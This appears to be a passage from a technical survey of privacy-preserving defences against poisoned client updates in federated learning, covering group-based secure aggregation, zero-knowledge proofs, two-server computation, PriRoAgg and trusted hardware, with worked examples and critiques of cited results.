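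| Compute scores on shared or encrypted values | from nothing to all pairwise distances | usually two servers, not to collude | clients, by many scores |
| Run the filter in protected hardware | whatever the approved program releases | the hardware's maker | clients, by any score |

### Scoring sums of small groups

Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021) propose a method called SHARE in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*. The server divides the clients into random groups, uses secure aggregation within each group, and then applies a rule such as Krum or a trimmed mean to the group averages. This is bucketing, except that the server never sees the updates inside a bucket.

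Larger groups hide each client better, but a larger share of them contain an attacker, and the server has to drop the honest clients in those groups too. The table shows the expected results for random groups when 12 of 60 clients are malicious.

| Group size | Groups without an attacker | Honest clients grouped with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 37% |
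| 5 | 31% | 61% |
| 10 | 9% | 89% |

Velicheti and colleagues tested this federation on CIFAR-10 with IID data and attackers who trained on wrong labels. With groups of three, training succeeded with both Krum and a trimmed mean. Accuracy fell as the groups grew, and training eventually began to fail. When the server instead scored the groups using its own validation data, a method that doesn't need most groups to be clean, accuracy matched that of training without an attack at every group size tested.

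They attribute the trimmed mean's success to its tolerance for attackers. Because it discarded two thirds of the values, they claim it can withstand 40 attackers among 60 clients, or 13 when the clients are in groups of three, since each attacker could spoil a different group. But a trimmed mean discards values from both ends, so it cannot withstand a malicious majority. It more likely succeeded because the attack was mild and about half of the groups had no attacker.

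SHARE can regroup the same updates several times in a round and average the results, to recover honest updates that were discarded with a bad group. This weakens privacy, because the server sees each update in several different sums. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 10, 9 and 11, and SHARE groups them in all three pairs. The sums are 19 for A and B, 21 for A and C, and 20 for B and C. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 20, which is twice A's update. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of exposing an update approaches certainty as the number of regroupings grows.

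Grouping can reduce the overhead of secure aggregation, since clients exchange keys only within their group. Sixty clients form 1,770 pairs in a single group, but only 60 in groups of three. Each regrouping requires a new exchange.

Averaging in groups can also help the filter. Zhu and colleagues average updates in random buckets before applying a spectral filter, which removes a factor of $\log d$ from one term of their error bound, where $d$ is the number of parameters. They note that secure aggregation can compute the bucket averages. Their privacy protection assumes that the server follows the protocol and does not collude with clients. If a server controlled every other client in a bucket, it could subtract their updates and read the remaining one.

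### Finding individual clients with group tests

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses overlapping groups of clients to identify individual attackers. The idea comes from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests each mixture for a disease. A negative result clears everyone in the mixture.

Suppose A, B and D form one group and B, C and F form another, and only the second group tests positive. The first group's negative result largely clears B, which leaves C and F as suspects. If each client has a 20% prior chance of being malicious and each test is wrong 5% of the time, the probability of being malicious is now 49% for C and F, 5% for B and about 2% for A and D. C is honest and F is the attacker, but only a test of another group containing just one of them could tell them apart.

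FedGT makes the same kind of calculation for larger sets of groups. It estimates the number of attackers from the number of negative tests. It then removes either every client whose probability of being an attacker passes a cutoff, or the n most suspicious clients, where n is the estimated number of attackers. The remaining clients use ordinary secure aggregation.

The groups have to overlap enough to separate clients, but not so much that the server can isolate an update. Let $r$ be the smallest number of clients whose updates can remain after the server adds and subtracts multiples of the group sums. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that FedGT gives the same privacy as secure aggregation among $r$ clients. In the two-group example, $r$ is 3. If the groups are all three pairs of A, B and C, $r$ is 1, so there is no privacy. Good group designs come from error-correcting codes, which are used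 for the similar problem of locating errors in a message.

The server measures how well each group's average model performs on a small validation set. It also finds the direction in which the output layers of these models vary most and records each model's position along it. It then clusters the groups by these two numbers and labels the cluster with the best average performance as clean and the remaining groups as containing attackers. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged may therefore go undetected.

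Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that FedGT flags every client if all the tests are positive, but this cannot happen with their own test, because it always marks at least one group as clean. If every group contained an attacker, the least damaged groups would pass and some attackers would remain.

The FedGT experiments cover cross-silo federations and attackers who poison only their data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 15 clients and changed labels, FedGT misidentified few clients and reduced the attack's success far more than a geometric median computed under secure aggregation. The server tested the groups in a single round, which limits extra communication and privacy loss but lets a client escape detection if it starts its attack after that round.

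### Proofs of bounded length

A client can also prove that its hidden update passes a test. In RoFL, Lycklama and colleagues' system, each client sends a commitment to its update, a coded value that hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the update's length, or its largest absolute entry, is below a limit without learning anything else about the update. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

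The server can also combine the commitments to check the sum. RoFL verifies that the masks in the clients' messages add up to the total mask that the server removes, which exposes inconsistent masks. This is more efficient than making every client prove that it generated its masks correctly. The proof's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of values it covers, which matters when an update has millions of entries.

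Lycklama and colleagues set the limit on update length to 1.5 times the median length that clients report. Clients don't have to prove their reports, because a minority of false reports cannot move the median far. Honest clients shorten any update that exceeds the limit.

In their tests, one client in each round was malicious, out of 30 in a digit task and 40 on CIFAR-10. Without a length limit, a single update enlarged 30 or 100 times was enough to plant a backdoor. The limit prevented this, even against three attacks designed to work within it. It also stopped an attacker who took part in every round from making the model read ordinary 7s as 1s or classify green cars as birds.

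The limit failed against backdoors on rare inputs, such as 7s written in a European style or planes of one airline. The limit slowed the attacker, but the backdoor still reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Success on the ordinary targets stayed below 10% throughout.

An attacker can shift the model further on rare inputs than on common ones, because honest clients keep correcting mistakes on common inputs but have few examples of rare ones. Suppose updates are limited to a length of 1, and one attacker among 30 clients pushes the model by 1/30 in the same direction each round. If honest training reverses a fifth of the accumulated shift each round, the shift levels off at about 0.13. If honest training does not reverse the shift, it reaches 2.5 after 75 rounds, even though every update stayed within the limit. Adding a trigger pattern to common inputs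 has a similar effect, because it makes them rare.

The limit is also less effective against larger groups of attackers. On digits, the backdoor on ordinary inputs worked more than half the time once attackers made up 27% of the clients in each round. Lycklama and colleagues still consider a limit valuable in large cross-device federations, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the clients to take part regularly.

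In *EIFFeL* (2021), the clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update, and a proof that it passes a test, into secret shares, which reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. It sends one share of each to every other client, and the clients verify the proofs together under the server's supervision. The test can be a limit on the update's length or another rule, such as a minimum cosine similarity to a reference update.

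Both protocols check each update separately, so they cannot run Krum or a clustering filter, which compare updates from different clients. *PriRoAgg* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a dishonest server can still extract clients' data through active attacks, even though both protocols are described as protecting against such a server. In practice, clients must therefore trust the server to follow the protocol.

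### Two servers and pairwise distances

With two servers, a filter can compare updates that neither server can read. In the protocol from *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020), each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. If sums wrap around at 100, client A might split its update of 10 into 73 and 37, and client B might split its update of 9 into 52 and 57. The first server subtracts B's share from A's and gets 21. The second does the same and gets −20, which wraps to 80. Adding 21 and 80 gives 101, which wraps to 1, the true difference between the updates.

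The servers can add and subtract shares separately, but squaring a difference requires multiplication. They prepare for this by sharing random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c=ab$. To multiply two hidden numbers $x$ and $y$, they reveal to each other only $x-a$ and $y-b$, which look random, and then use

$$xy=c+(x-a)\,b+(y-b)\,a+(x-a)(y-b).$$

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side. The second server obtains the distance between every pair of updates and uses these distances to run Krum, Multi-Krum or another distance-based filter. The first server learns only the final average. The filter produces the same average as it would without encryption, so it also makes the same mistakes.

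The protocol puts little burden on clients. Their upload time at most doubles, they don't have to coordinate with one another, and the protocol still works if some drop out. In a test by He and colleagues, running Krum with five clients and a network of 1.2 million parameters added a moderate overhead. The servers had to compute about 12 million squared differences. With 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, they would have to compute about 8 billion, 700 times as many, and each would need its own random numbers prepared in advance.

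The clients must trust the two servers not to combine their shares, which would reveal every update. They must also accept that one server sees all the distances. According to He and colleagues, distances reveal only how similar clients are and little about any particular parameter of a large model. Hou and colleagues object that a curious server might use distances to reconstruct updates in BREA and ByzSecAgg, two protocols that run Multi-Krum with a single server and also reveal the distances to it.

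The distances between all pairs of updates determine their arrangement, except for its position, rotation and reflection. Knowing a few of the updates can then help the second server work out the rest. Suppose A, B and D in the seven-client round tell it what they sent. E's squared distances from them are 1.64, 1.30 and 1.28, and the only point that fits all three is E's update, (0.2, 1.0). For a model with 1.7 million parameters, recovering an update exactly this way would require about 1.7 million known updates, which is unrealistic. But each known update narrows the possibilities, and the server may be able to tell from the distances alone which hospitals have similar patients.

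### The cost of hiding the distances too

Nguyen and colleagues built a version of FLAME that computes its distances, clusters and length limits on values secret-shared between two servers, so that neither server has to see them. They replaced HDBSCAN with the simpler DBSCAN because building HDBSCAN's tree on hidden values would take a great deal of computation. The change hardly affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the private version removed every poisoned model, while the ordinary version accepted some.

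The computation was up to 1,000 times slower than ordinary FLAME. With 100 clients and the Reddit language model, one round took about six hours (22,082 seconds). At that speed, 100 rounds would take almost 26 days. Nguyen and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because phones are often unavailable anyway. But they ran the servers on a fast local network, and two organisations that clients trust not to collude would probably have a slower connection between them.

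Homomorphic encryption lets a single server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. PEAR, a method described by Bhaskar and colleagues, uses it to compute similarity scores and weight clients' updates. Hou and colleagues report that such encryption requires 1,000 to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary federated learning. They also note that two existing filtering schemes handle only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network.

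### Revealing only totals with PriRoAgg

Hou and colleagues' PriRoAgg (paper revised in 2025) uses neither the second server nor the distances. The server learns only the sum, over all clients, of an agreed function of their updates. Clients compute the function themselves and prove they did so correctly, using shares that they distribute among one another.

The sharing method produces less data than EIFFeL's. A client cuts its update into $K$ pieces, adds $T$ pieces of random noise and encodes them all in a polynomial. Each client receives one value of the polynomial, which is $1/K$ the size of the update. Up to $T$ clients can pool their values without learning anything about the update, while $K+T$ clients can recover it. With 40 clients and $K=27$, the setting for CIFAR-10, the shares of an update total about 1.5 times its size, compared with 40 times for full-size shares.

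One version of PriRoAgg uses the total number of positive signs for each parameter. If enough clients agree on the sign, the server applies the summed change. Otherwise, it reverses the change to counter a possible backdoor. But the paper sets the threshold at one more than $T$, which was about 30% of the clients. At least half of the clients always share a sign, so this rule would never reverse anything. The experiments presumably used a higher threshold.

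The other version approximates the geometric median by weighting each update by one divided by its length. The server needs only two totals to compute

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_i \Delta_i/\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}{\sum_i 1/\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}.$$

In the seven-client round, this gives (0.65, 0.13), which is 0.22 from the honest mean. F gets less than 3% of the weight because its update is long, and E keeps 16%. But a very short update gets a very large weight, so one client could shrink the average almost to zero unless the protocol also limits the weights.

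The table shows Hou and colleagues' test results with IID data and 10% to 30% malicious clients. Each accuracy figure is the lowest across six untargeted attacks. PriRoAgg used the weighted average against those attacks and the sign rule against backdoors.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, clothing images | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10% | 94% | 62% |
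| RoFL, limit on the largest entry | 12% | 100% | 43% |
| EIFFeL, limit on length | 76% | 100% | 39% |
| EIFFeL, cosine similarity | 10% | 100% | 41% |
| PriRoAgg | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Proofs about single updates did little to stop the backdoors, which fits the findings of Lycklama and colleagues. The comparison may be unfair to other methods, because Multi-Krum reached only 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under simple random noise. In Al-Masri's test, it reached 73% under large random noise with uneven data, which should have been harder.

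PriRoAgg was also faster than EIFFeL, but the timing tests used ten clients and 1,000 parameters by default. An update for a network with 1.7 million parameters is 1,700 times as long. PriRoAgg can remove clients that cheat in the protocol, but it does not identify clients that follow the protocol and submit poisoned updates. It therefore works as a robust average rather than a filter, and does not give the operator a list of suspects.

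*EIFL* (2026) gives a better idea of how much time and data cryptography requires for somewhat larger models, although its protocol addresses a different threat by letting clients detect a server that forges the combined result. With 20 clients and updates of 60,000 values, the listed steps took each client about 1.4 seconds per round, and each client sent about 370 kilobytes. If time and data both grew in proportion to the size of the update, 1.7 million values would take about 40 seconds and 10 megabytes. This is manageable for a hospital but less so for a phone, and it doesn't include any check for poisoning.

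### Filtering inside protected hardware

The last approach lets a program see the individual updates but hides them from the people who run the server. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps the program's data secret and prevents outsiders from changing how it runs. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) present a Google design that combines this hardware with open-source code so that outsiders can verify how the server handles clients' data. They argue that cryptographic protocols among many parties scale poorly and are vulnerable to sybil attacks.

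Clients need proof that the right program is running before they send anything. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) explains how this works in a system that collects statistics from users' devices. The operator publishes the program's source code and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. The client then checks that

- the running program has the published hash;
- the program started with acceptable settings;
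- the encryption key comes from the protected hardware.

Inside protected hardware, a server could run any of the filters from the earlier sections on unmasked updates. This would avoid the large slowdown of computing on shared values, although the protection itself slows computation somewhat. Clients would have to trust the hardware's maker instead of a second server. That trust has limits, since researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier generations of such processors.

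Publishing the code also lets attackers see exactly how the filter works. FLDetector missed far more attackers once they knew its method, and SURA failed when attackers had its ten test images. The operator could publish the code and keep the images secret, but clients then couldn't check part of what the program does with their updates.

The program's output can also reveal information about clients. If it lists the rejected clients, the operator learns whose updates are unusual, and over many rounds this could expose an honest client with rare data. But if it releases only the average, the operator cannot investigate or ban anyone. The program could keep its own record of flags and report a client only after many of them.

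He and colleagues note that Google has used secure aggregation on Android phones. When a product such as the Gboard keyboard uses it across a whole round, the server cannot score individual phones' updates. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes how confidential computations would let a device restrict the server to a fixed set of approved programs. The server could then filter individual updates again, but only if the operator includes a filter among those programs.
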